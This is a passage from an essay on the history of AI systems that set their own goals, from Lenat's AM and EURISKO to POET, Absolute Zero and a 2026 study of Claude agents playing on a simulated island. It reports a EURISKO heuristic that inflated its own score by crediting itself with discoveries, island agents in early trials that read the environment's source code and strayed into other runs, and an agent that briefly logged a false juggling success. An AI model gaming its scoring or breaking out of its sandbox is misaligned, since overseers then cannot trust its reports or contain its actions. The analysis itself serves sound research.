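As training went on, the controller's experiments became longer, even though longer ones were penalized more, because the model could already predict the results of short ones. The model also got better at predicting the results of new experiments, so the controller gradually found fewer results that the model couldn't predict.

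The second test used pure thought experiments, small recurrent networks that received no input and only computed. The reward was information gain, which declined steadily after a short initial phase, partly because each new experiment adds less to what the model has already learned. The experiments were also very short. Randomly generated ones stopped after 1.6 steps on average, and later ones were only slightly longer than earlier ones. Herrmann and colleagues call both tests "initial steps" and warn that generating connection strengths directly may not work well for large networks.

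### From small worlds to AGI

Schmidhuber said in 2024 that AIs which set their own goals had existed in his laboratory for decades. He was describing machines like these, and in that sense he was right, though whether such goals are really the machine's own is a separate question. The papers show that curiosity can make a machine explore better than chance, and that a machine can keep adding tasks without losing old skills. The experiments were done in a world of 100 states, on one photograph, at one table and on a simulated plane. Worlds this small let researchers check exactly what the machine has learned, but none of the experiments measured how the methods perform as the world gets steadily larger.

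In his talks Schmidhuber goes much further, and expects the same principles, on cheaper computers, to produce an artificial scientist more capable than any person. He took this possibility seriously even in 2011, a year before his colleagues tested a system with 80 main neurons. He advised then against releasing a general version of PowerPlay on the internet, where it might acquire more computers and come into conflict with what people want.

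Cheaper computers alone would not close that gap. In PowerPlay's search, every extra bit in a proposal halves the computing time it gets in a given round, so the millionfold gain Schmidhuber expects would allow only about 20 extra bits.

He answers that new skills can build on old ones. If the solver can already do most of what a skill requires, the missing part may be only a few bits long, and the search stays short however advanced the skill is. The average of 2.9 changed connections is some evidence for this, but PowerPlay selected those tasks because they were easy to add. The approach could lead to AGI only if an unbroken series of small steps connected simple play to the hardest things people do, and if the machine could find those steps among the vast number that lead nowhere useful.

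The laboratory is still working on how a machine could choose its experiments. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) write that large neural networks have given researchers a good grasp of learning itself, but that generating tasks that lead to continued progress "remains an open problem". A machine can measure learning progress, information gain and compression progress only after it has done the learning, so a machine with limited time has to guess beforehand where the next discovery lies.

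They prove that such guesses can be better than chance. Under their assumptions, the probability of another breakthrough in compressing something falls exponentially with the time since the last one, so a machine should usually leave a subject that has stopped yielding breakthroughs. They confirm the trend on three very simple kinds of computer. The result describes averages, so it gives little help with a particular problem that looks exhausted but has one deep discovery left.

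## Other programs and robots that chose their own tasks, 1976 to 2020

In the mid-1970s, some fifteen years before Schmidhuber's first curious machine, Douglas Lenat was working at Stanford on how a program might guess where the next discovery lies. Robotics researchers in Paris and Bordeaux later built a long series of machines that chose their own tasks. They knew and cited Schmidhuber's papers, so unlike Lenat, they did not come to the idea independently. But they tried it on different machines and eventually changed what the machine chooses.

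### AM and its agenda

Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that proposed new concepts in elementary mathematics and looked for relations between them. He gave it 115 starting concepts, such as sets, equality and the composition of two operations. These were meant to be roughly the concepts a four-year-old has, so they included no numbers. Each concept had about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalizations and so on, most of them empty. AM also had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which were far more sophisticated than a four-year-old's. According to one, if a condition is hardly ever met, a looser version of it might be more interesting.

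All AM did was choose a slot and work on it. At any moment it had about 4,000 slots it could try to fill, but a typical run of one hour's computing covered only about 200 tasks, so its results depended almost entirely on which tasks it chose.

AM kept its proposed tasks on a list called the agenda. A heuristic that proposed a task had to attach a reason, with a number for how good the reason was. AM then rated the task as follows and always carried out the one with the highest rating:

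(√(*R*₁² + *R*₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

Each *R* is the rating of one reason, and the first bracket may not exceed 1. *A*, *F* and *C* are the values of the type of action, the slot and the concept. Suppose the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, with *A* = 100, *F* = 700 and *C* = 800, and four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first bracket is 0.648 and the second is 630, so the task is rated 408. The rating also determined how long AM could spend on the task, in this case about 41 seconds.

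Lenat had made up the formula as a first guess and expected to have to change it, but it mattered little. When he made AM pick at random from the top twenty tasks, each major discovery took about three times as much computing. Giving all the starting concepts the same initial value had a similar effect, and AM still made much the same discoveries. Most of AM's ability therefore lay in the heuristics that put tasks on the agenda.

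### How AM reached prime numbers

AM arrived at numbers through equality. It looked for examples of equal things and found very few, so the heuristic about rarely met conditions led it to try a looser version. One result was "same size". AM then applied an operation called Canonize, which looks for a standard form such that two lists have the same size exactly when their standard forms are equal. It found one by replacing every element with the letter T. A list of three things becomes (T T T), which can represent the number 3.

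Old operations on lists now gave AM arithmetic. Joining two lists of T's is addition, for example. AM went on to define multiplication, then its inverse, and then the divisors of a number. At this point another heuristic applied, which recommended looking at the inputs for which an operation gives extreme results. AM therefore collected the numbers with very few divisors:

- It found no numbers with no divisors.
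- It found one number with one divisor, namely 1.
- It found 24 numbers with two divisors, such as 13.
- It found 11 numbers with three divisors, such as 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49.

The numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM estimated the probability of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the value of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user told AM to call these numbers "Primes".

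AM then examined ways of writing numbers as products. For 12 these are 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. It found that each number in its examples had a product made up only of primes, and then that no number had more than one such product. This is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, but AM had no concept of proof, so it could only conjecture it. The same steps with sums in place of products led to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM predicted that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless", because its concept of primes came from division and had no close link to addition.

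In all, AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them acceptable and about two dozen significant, and called most of the rest "real losers". During one unproductive period, AM kept composing the operation Compose with itself. It also explored numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat thought this was a waste of time until it led to an interesting theory. The mathematician Ramanujan had studied the same numbers in 1915.

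### How much of this was Lenat's doing?

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), the computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's account of AM overstated what the program did. Lenat had presented AM as a simple, uniform system that relied on general heuristics, but Ritchie and Hanna found that his descriptions were not very consistent with one another and that some crucial steps seemed to depend on special-purpose mechanisms.

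AM discovered numbers largely by using concepts Lenat had supplied. One of them, Canonize, came with its own heuristics and accounted for most of the step from "same size" to numbers. Another was the bag, a collection that can contain the same thing more than once, and Lenat later conceded that supplying it made the discovery of arithmetic less significant. In the best run, a person gave AM faster methods for finding square roots, factorizations and divisors. Lenat also tidied the wording of the printed example and cut tasks he considered boring, and he told his readers he had done so.

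Lenat tested whether the heuristics were general by adding some concepts from plane geometry, such as points, lines and triangles, but no new heuristics. AM then rediscovered congruent and similar triangles, which is hard to explain if the heuristics merely encoded number theory. He also had a rule against adding any heuristic that would help with only one discovery. Without a full account of the program, though, nobody else could check how closely he had followed it. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success in its behavior but "a methodological failure of AI", because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it worked and why it stopped.

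### EURISKO and the space fleets

AM did stop. According to Lenat, its heuristics suited the concepts it started with, but it could not write good new ones for the concepts it discovered. By the time it was studying numbers, it often had to rely on heuristics about objects in general.

Lenat's next program, described in *EURISKO* (1983), was meant to fix this. It treated heuristics like any other concepts, so one heuristic could revise another. For example, a rule that had worked many times was a candidate for generalization. EURISKO once generalized such a rule by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version was no better, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules against making that kind of change again.

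EURISKO became famous for playing in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, many with ten or more possible values, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat entered by hand 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the design, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and tried to turn the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. This took about 1,300 hours of computing.

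EURISKO entered the 1981 tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missiles. Most opponents had about twenty big ships with one huge gun each. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost 15 ships and its opponent lost 5. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 left and the opponent had one. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with it had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet of fast, unarmored ships.

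Lenat said he read through EURISKO's results about every twelve hours of machine time, threw out heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He also said that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so after the first hit they still had enough. Experienced players missed such tricks partly because they designed fleets that would make sense in a real war.

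EURISKO also found a loophole in its own scoring. One heuristic, H59, rose almost to the maximum value of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture. Because heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, they could also have changed any safeguard written in that code. Lenat finally made a small part of the program impossible for them to change. A machine that scores its own progress needs some protection of this kind, so part of it must stay fixed, much as Turing expected.

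### Why the discoveries dried up

EURISKO's record outside the game was mixed. In chip design, it designed a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown wrote that AM had apparently been limited by its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. They wrote that adding the study of heuristics as another field had seemed a straightforward remedy. It proved much harder, for a reason Lenat had given in the EURISKO paper.

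AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering these programs. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful mathematical concept. For example, the program for "set of sets" checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives "list of lists". AM was in effect exploring short Lisp programs, and many of them happened to be interesting mathematics.

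AM stopped making useful discoveries as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, because most changes to a long program break it. Altering heuristics almost always produced useless ones, even at the start, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long. EURISKO began to find useful heuristics only after Lenat had spent years dividing them into small parts with specific functions, which cut their average length from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO also had to keep inventing new types of part, about one for every seven heuristics, or it would eventually have stopped making progress again.

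This explanation seems right to me, and it counts against the hope that a program can simply be left running. AM found good new tasks easily while its language suited its subject, and people had chosen both the language and the subject. Lenat concluded that a program needed more knowledge to start from, so in 1984 he began Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

### A robot dog on a play mat

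Both of Lenat's programs depended on people's ideas of what makes a concept interesting. Learning progress, the measure Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, needs far less knowledge of the subject. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used it to control a robot in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), calling their method Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. They worked in developmental robotics, which uses robots to study how children develop and applies ideas from child development to build better robots.

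The robot stores each experience as a situation, an action and its outcome. At first all experiences belong to one region. When a region contains more than a set number of experiences, the method splits it in two along one dimension, such as the direction of the head or the force of a movement. It chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and record of errors, so the robot can calculate learning progress separately for each.

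To choose an action, the robot considers several candidates, checks which region each belongs to, and usually takes the one whose region shows the most progress. Sometimes it acts at random so that it also gets experience in regions that look unpromising.

The regions keep the robot from earning a reward just by moving on to something easier. If the robot kept one record of errors for everything, its error would fall sharply whenever it turned from blowing leaves to a blank wall. Because each region has its own record, the robot shows no progress on either the leaves or the wall.

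In the Playground Experiment, the researchers put a Sony AIBO, a robot the size of a small dog, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, bite, and bash with a front leg. Simple sensors detected whether it could see an object, had something in its mouth, or had made something move. It could bite one toy and bash another that hung within reach.

The robot's behavior went through several stages:

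1. It moved more or less at random and mostly missed the toys.
2. It concentrated on one type of action at a time, such as biting, but did so in all directions, whether or not a toy was there.
3. It began to direct its actions at the toys, but often chose the wrong one, such as biting the toy it could only bash.
4. It bit the toy it could bite and bashed the toy it could bash.

By the end the robot had learned what psychologists call *affordances*, the things an object lets a particular agent do. Nobody had programmed the order of the stages or rewarded the robot for biting or bashing. The order makes sense because the method has to cut a region several times before it contains only bites aimed at one toy, and until then the successes are mixed with many failures.

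The experiment imitated a baby better than anything Lenat built, but the robot had much less to discover. The researchers had provided the three types of action, sensors that reported only what mattered, and a mat with very few things on it. Once the robot had learned which toy to bite, it had little left to make progress on.

### From choosing actions to choosing goals

A robot rewarded for better predictions learns what its actions do, but it may not learn to do anything in particular. It might predict that a cup will fall over when pushed, yet be unable to move the cup to the edge of the table. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), therefore distinguishes motivation based on knowledge, which concerns prediction, from motivation based on competence, which concerns control. In the second kind,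 the agent sets its own goals and is rewarded for achieving them.

Choosing goals before movements can also make exploration much easier. The humanoid robot in Schmidhuber's laboratory had nearly 2.2 billion possible moves in the full version of its problem, but many different body movements put the hand in the same place. A robot that picks places for its hand to reach and then looks for movements that get it there can cover those places without trying every movement.

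Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair (*z*, *R*). The first part, *z*, is a compact description of the goal, and the second, *R*, is a function that measures progress toward it. For the goal of moving a cup to a point on a table, *z* could be the two coordinates of the point, and *R* could pay 1 if the cup is within five centimeters of it and 0 otherwise. All the points on the table together form a *goal space*. A *goal-conditioned policy* is a rule that takes both the present situation and *z* and gives the next action:

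π(situation, *z*) → action

Learning about one point on the table then helps a neural network with nearby points. The agent can also learn from failures. If it aims for the left edge and the cup ends up in the middle, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of moving the cup to the middle.

Early autotelic agents stored pairs of movements and outcomes. According to Colas and colleagues, this method let real robots learn skills as complicated as using one tool to reach another. But it often generalized poorly, and it could not easily handle camera images unless people had written software to process them first. In the late 2010s researchers began to replace the stored pairs with large neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

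*CURIOUS*, by Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), is a good example. A simulated robot arm faced blocks on a table and had four types of goal within its abilities: moving its hand to a point, pushing a block to a point, lifting a block to a point, and stacking one block on another. The researchers also added goals for blocks it could not reach. The agent tested itself from time to time and calculated its learning progress on each type from the change in its success rate. It then chose type *i* with probability

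*p*ᵢ = ε/*N* + (1 − ε) × |*LP*ᵢ| / Σ|*LP*|

Here *N* is the number of types, *LP* is learning progress, Σ is the sum over all types, and ε is the share of choices the agent makes at random. Suppose there are five types, the four above and an impossible one, and ε is 0.4. The agent has mastered reaching and cannot yet stack. Over its recent tests, its success rate has risen by 15 percentage points on pushing and by 5 on lifting. It will choose pushing 53% of the time, lifting 23%, and each of the other three 8%.

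The agent concentrated first on reaching, then on pushing and lifting, and finally on stacking. Choosing by learning progress helped most when there were many impossible goals to waste time on. The formula uses the absolute value of the change in success, so a fall counts as much as a rise. As a result, the agent went back to practice a skill if it began to forget it or if a sensor fault spoiled it.

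The agent chose the type of goal and the exact target, such as where on the table to push the block. But people had written the four types and the test of success for each, so the agent could not add a fifth. In 2020 some of the same researchers built IMAGINE, an agent that went a little further by describing its goals in sentences. A simulated partner described what the agent had just done, and the agent recombined words from these descriptions to make new goals. An agent that had learned about growing animals could set itself the goal of growing a plant, and might then discover that plants need water.

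Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, rated IMAGINE and other agents against a list of abilities that help children learn. They gave IMAGINE full marks for setting its own goals, for open-ended learning and for learning new tasks from a few attempts. They gave it no marks for hierarchical learning, in which a child combines simple skills into complex ones. The full marks for open-ended learning were generous, since all of IMAGINE's goals were combinations of words its partner had used, in a small simulated world.

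## Recent agents that generate their own goals

IMAGINE made new goals by recombining words its partner had used, and most earlier agents had even fewer possible goals. From about 2019, researchers tried to give agents more goals in two ways. Some wrote programs that generate many training tasks and make them harder as the learner improves. Others later used language models, which are trained on a vast amount of human writing and can describe far more goals than an engineer could list.

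### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, took as their model evolution, the only process that has produced human-level intelligence. Evolution produced both problems and their solutions, such as leaves high up in trees and giraffes to eat them. They doubted that anyone could plan a course of training from today's machines to general intelligence, because nobody knows which intermediate skills it would need.

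Their program, POET, applies this idea to a small problem. A simulated walker with two legs has to cross a two-dimensional obstacle course without falling. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and it solves the course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. Courses differ in the height of their stumps, the width of their gaps, the height and number of their steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained neural network, and then repeats three operations:

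1. It makes random changes to courses whose walkers already score at least 200. It keeps a new course only if the walker that inherits it scores between 50 and 300 at the start, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial.
2. It trains each walker a little more on its own course.
3. It tries out walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

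The third operation was essential. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle forward without standing up. This worked well enough that further training never got it to stand. POET put a copy of the walker on a course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved this copy back to the flat course, where more training raised its score to 349. The original walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computing. When Wang and colleagues switched off all such transfers, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest category.

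They also tried to train new walkers directly on some of the hard courses POET had solved. On three of these courses, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to avoid falling by stopping in front of the first big obstacle. Training on a series of courses that gradually approached the target worked better, but it usually succeeded only in the easiest of three categories, even with as much computing as POET had used.

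The comparison favors POET somewhat, because the researchers chose the test courses from those POET had solved. They admit that POET can't guarantee a solution to any particular course someone chooses. Still, the results are relevant to the worry that PowerPlay, which always takes the easiest new task, may never get to anything valuable. If learning a hard skill requires unlikely intermediate steps, it helps to work on many tasks at once and keep checking whether what was learned on one has become useful for another.

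Each run of POET took about ten days on 256 processor cores and could only produce walkers for five kinds of obstacle. Wang and colleagues note that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce a machine that writes poetry. Training on obstacle courses won't produce one either. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, concedes that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimization.

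### A larger space of games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, a much richer space of tasks. A program generated three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games, and agents learned to play them by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained several generations of agents, each learning from the best agent of the previous one. They judged agents by how their scores were spread over many tasks, because they wanted broad competence rather than brilliance at a few games. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the games kept out of training, and those games were impossible for people too. In 2023 DeepMind introduced AdA, an agent that could work out an unfamiliar task in such a world by trial and error about as quickly as a person.

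These are among the strongest results for breadth from agents that had no human demonstrations to copy. But a separate program, not the learner, creates and assigns the games in XLand and the courses in POET. One can count the program and the learner as a single system that sets its own goals, but those goals must fit the format people designed for it.

### Goals in words

*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) explains why language might loosen this restriction. An agent that stores the goal of reaching a garden as a picture may try to reproduce everything in the picture, including the color of the sky, which it can't control. The words "go to the garden" leave out the sky. Words also combine easily into new goals, as in IMAGINE, and much of an old skill may carry over to a goal with similar wording.

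However, most combinations of words describe goals that are impossible or pointless. An agent with limited time therefore needs some idea of which goals are worth trying. Teodorescu and colleagues suggested that a language model could supply it, and compared the model's knowledge to the common sense a culture has accumulated.

This differs greatly from Schmidhuber's baby, which learns how the world works mostly by itself. A language model starts with a record of what many people have found worth doing. That record makes good goals much easier to find, but it also makes the agent's own contribution harder to tell.

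### A model that writes its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write its own training problems. Each problem consists of a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The system can make three kinds of problem from this by hiding one part:

- Given the program and the 3, predict the 7.
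- Given the program and the 7, find an input that produces it.
- Given several pairs of inputs and outputs, write the program. The model sees only half of the pairs, and its program has to work on the other half as well.

The same model proposes the problems and solves them. Before the system accepts a proposal, it runs the proposed program to check that it works and returns something. It rejects programs that use certain risky software packages, and it runs each program twice to check that the output stays the same. That output then serves as the correct answer, so no person has to write problems or mark solutions.

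The model earns a reward for each correct solution and another for proposing good problems. To calculate the second reward, the system has the model attempt the problem several times and finds the share *r* of attempts that succeed. The reward is 1 − *r*, or zero if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a problem the model solves twice earns 0.75, and one it solves six times earns 0.25. The model should therefore propose problems it can barely solve.

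This reward measures how hard a problem is for the model now, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the model can expect to learn. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the model can only guess whether the output will be odd or even. The guesses are right about half the time, so the reward stays near 0.5 however long the training lasts. Schmidhuber's 1990 design had the same flaw and could get stuck in front of television static. Running the program twice doesn't help, because the same input always gives the same output. A reward for learning progress would be close to zero here.

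Despite this weakness, the method worked. The researchers applied it to several models, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters that specialized in code. They then tested the results on standard benchmarks, with these average scores in percent:

| Model | Coding | Math | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
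| Best earlier rival, trained on 57,000 math problems that people had selected | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the maker's own version for following instructions | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

The gain in math is the most interesting result because the model had practiced only on problems about code. Comparable models trained on coding problems selected by humans gained an average of only 0.65 points in math. The first PowerPlay experiments had left open whether self-chosen practice helps with tasks the system didn't choose, and here it clearly did.

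The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. In the table, the maker's own instruction-following version scored nearly as high in math, which suggests that some of the model's new math ability may have been fairly easy to bring out. A model's starting ability also seems to matter a lot. The Qwen code models gained 5.7 points overall with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2, less than it gained from another method that used human-selected problems.

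Some other recent systems rewrite their own code and keep the changes that raise their score on a fixed benchmark. They may find methods that nobody had thought of, but they don't set their own goals, because people chose the benchmark. Absolute Zero's model does choose its own problems, but only within three types and under a reward rule that people wrote.

### Thirteen agents on an island

All these systems have a designer's objective, meaning a fixed rule, written by people, for judging which goals are worth pursuing. In POET it is the range from 50 to 300 points, and in Absolute Zero it is 1 − *r*. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT tried doing without one in *Is this machine playing?* (2026). They gave an AI coding assistant a body on a simulated island and assigned it no task. Cloos told Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, that the team wanted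 to see what such agents do "when you don't really tell them what to do".

The assistant was Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, and the researchers called the resulting agent Eko. Eko received a text listing the position, size, shape and color of everything on the island, but no pictures. It could walk to a point, jump, stop, and pick up, put down or throw things. The island had platforms of various heights, including a tall column called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The researchers had also hidden a rule that new cubes appear if the rock hits something hard enough.

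Each run lasted 30 hours. A session began with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour the system reset the island and started a new session without the old conversation, keeping only the agent's files. The most important files were a log of past events, which the agent could add to but was told never to rewrite, and a file of knowledge and techniques, which it was supposed to keep up to date. It could also save programs it wrote. The model's weights (its connection strengths) never changed, so whatever the agent learned had to be in its files.

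The hourly restarts were also practical, because without them the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The researchers had to seal the agents off from the rest of the computer. In early trials, some agents had read the island's source code or wandered into other runs, and some had worked out that they were in an experiment.

The main study had thirteen runs with identical starting conditions. The agents built towers, climbed, laid out patterns, invented simple sports and experimented with the island's physics, but in very different proportions. Agent 9 got onto the Spire in its second hour and discovered in its third that the rock makes cubes. It then spelled its name in cubes, lost the ring in the sea and built a heart to commemorate it. Later it used ten cubes as bowling pins, and from hour 15 on it laid out a different pattern every hour. Agent 12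 drew figures on the ground in 25 sessions in a row, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, and never got onto a platform. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, one of them only in the final hour.

Cloos and colleagues argue that this behavior has four features of play that researchers have described in people and animals: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the player pursues for their own sake and drops easily. They leave open whether the machine enjoys it.

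One of their examples also shows an agent checking its own success. Agent 10, trying to juggle two cubes, counted ten successful rounds, recorded the feat and built a monument to it. It then tried fifty rounds, and its program reported that all of them had succeeded in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent concluded that it had been grabbing the cubes right after letting go of them. It withdrew its claim, added a longer pause and managed ten proper rounds in 30.7 seconds. The agent found the false score without help, though only after recording it as fact in its notes, whereas in EURISKO it was Lenat who noticed that a heuristic had credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

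### Did the agents learn anything?

The researchers gave each of the thirteen agents four tasks, with one hour per task. They gave the same tasks to thirteen new agents that used the same model but had empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
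| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | About the same | About the same |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so the first task depends on knowing that the rock makes more. One newcomer discovered this during the test. After building two towers and declaring the task complete, it went exploring and fetched the rock as "a fun challenge". When it noticed an extra cube nearby, it began throwing the rock on purpose, and it ended up with at least five towers. Aimless exploration can therefore help even within an hour, which makes the experienced agents' lead more believable but also suggests that part of it came from having started exploring earlier.

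The experienced agents showed no clear gain in building the tallest tower. The researchers suggest that an hour may be long enough to learn that skill from scratch. But two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than every newcomer's, so something in their notes may have hurt their performance.

The team tested the role of the notes directly. They picked three agents, erased every mention of one item from each agent's memory files, and compared the edited agent with the original over five one-hour attempts at each task:

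- Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock. It went from six towers to two on average, and its scores on the other three tasks did not change significantly.
- Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing in mid-jump. The time it needed to throw a block onto the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. It also got *more* objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which is slower but more reliable.
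- Agent 7 lost a false belief, namely that towers must be built by throwing blocks because placing them doesn't work reliably. Its towers then became significantly taller.

This is unusually direct evidence of what a machine has learned and where it stores that knowledge. Nobody can delete one skill from a trained neural network and leave the rest intact by editing a few sentences. The evidence is still narrow, because the researchers selected the three agents and all five attempts in each set used the same agent's notes.

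False beliefs were a serious problem. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body by only about two centimeters, and advised against wasting time on climbing. Other agents regularly climbed the platforms by jumping, but agent 12 followed its own advice and never collected the evidence that would have corrected its belief. Another agent concluded that the ring flies farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no air. The instructions told the agents to mark what they had verified and rewrite anything they disproved, but that only helps an agent that keeps testing its beliefs.

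### A technique the designers did not know about

Six of the thirteen agents discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, and they tested their explanation. The island's designers had planned for agents to discover what the rock does, but they had not known about this effect.

When Agent 1 threw a block straight up from a standing position, the block reached a height of 19.55, just short of the Spire's top at 20. The agent expected a throw during a jump to reach about 26, but the block reached 32. It then guessed that the block takes on some of the body's upward speed. If so, a block thrown during the fall should reach a lower height than one thrown from the ground, even though it starts from higher up. The agent wrote down this prediction, tested it and measured 16.27.

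The island's code shows that the explanation was right. It calculates the velocity of a thrown object as

*s* × **d** + 6 × **up** + 0.35 × **v**

where *s* is the speed the agent chooses (at most 10), **d** is the direction of the throw, **up** is a step of length 1 straight upward, and **v** is the velocity of the agent's body. A full-strength throw straight up from the ground therefore starts at 16 meters per second. If the body is rising at 20 meters per second, the block starts at 23 and climbs about twice as far, because the height gained grows with the square of the speed.

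Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had added this rule while writing the island's code. Nobody on the team had asked for it, and no person had noticed it before the agents discovered it. A ball in the real world also keeps the velocity of the person who throws it, and the human text used to train the model surely included that fact many times. But the agent still had to find out whether it held on this island. The throw during the fall was a good test because the rival explanation, that the block simply starts from higher up, predicts the opposite result.

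### What came from the prompt and what from the model

The agents had no task, but they read a file that described them as naturally curious agents that got bored easily and loved "exploring and learning new things". An agent that explores after reading this might just be following instructions.

The researchers therefore ran five more agents without that file and with a system prompt that gave little more than the locations of the workspace and the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that describing Eko as curious did not produce the variety. However, there were only five such agents, and sorting their activities into a fixed list of categories could hide some differences.

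The agents in the control runs also still received the automatic request to continue and had both memory files with their instructions. The instructions in the knowledge file told them to write notes that would "guide future behavior" and suggested a special label for hypotheses, with a reminder to note what would confirm or refute each one. Anyone who keeps notes like that is likely to do some experiments. Running five agents without such a file would have better tested whether the scientific habits, as opposed to the towers and drawings, came from the model.

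The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the reduced prompt. The team gave the full description, including curiosity, to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten agents reported reaching the Spire. Smaller Claude models also played, but much less. By the researchers' measure, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 over the first ten hours. The tendency to find things to do therefore seems to come mainly from how a company trained its model, but the study does not identify which part of the training was responsible.

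Human writing clearly supplied many of the goals. An agent that had never read anything would be unlikely to think of bowling, sundials or the constellation Orion. Cloos and colleagues reply that the agents can't just have been replaying their training, because the island was new and the agents learned facts about it that improved their later performance. The agents did learn new facts, but that doesn't show that their goals were new. They also don't fit neatly into Schmidhuber's contrast between machines that set their own goals and machines that imitate people, because they did a good deal of both.

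The learning had limits as well. An agent's notes grew steadily over the 30 hours, and it rarely deleted anything. The system loaded the whole knowledge file into every new session, so if the notes kept growing, they would eventually exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. The notes also stayed valid only because the island's physics never changed, so the experiment did not test how the agents would cope with distribution shift. Since the model's weights stayed fixed, an agent could learn more about the island without getting better at reasoning about what it found.

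## Whether a machine can have goals of its own

The agents on the simulated island decided for themselves to go bowling, but nothing was at stake for them. Skeptics raise this objection against every machine that sets its own goals. They argue that the goals aren't really the machine's own because nothing matters to it, and that a machine can't be generally intelligent if nothing matters to it. This objection goes further than Lovelace's remark that a machine originates nothing, because a machine could often surprise its designers and still not care about anything.

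### Dreyfus and the horse race

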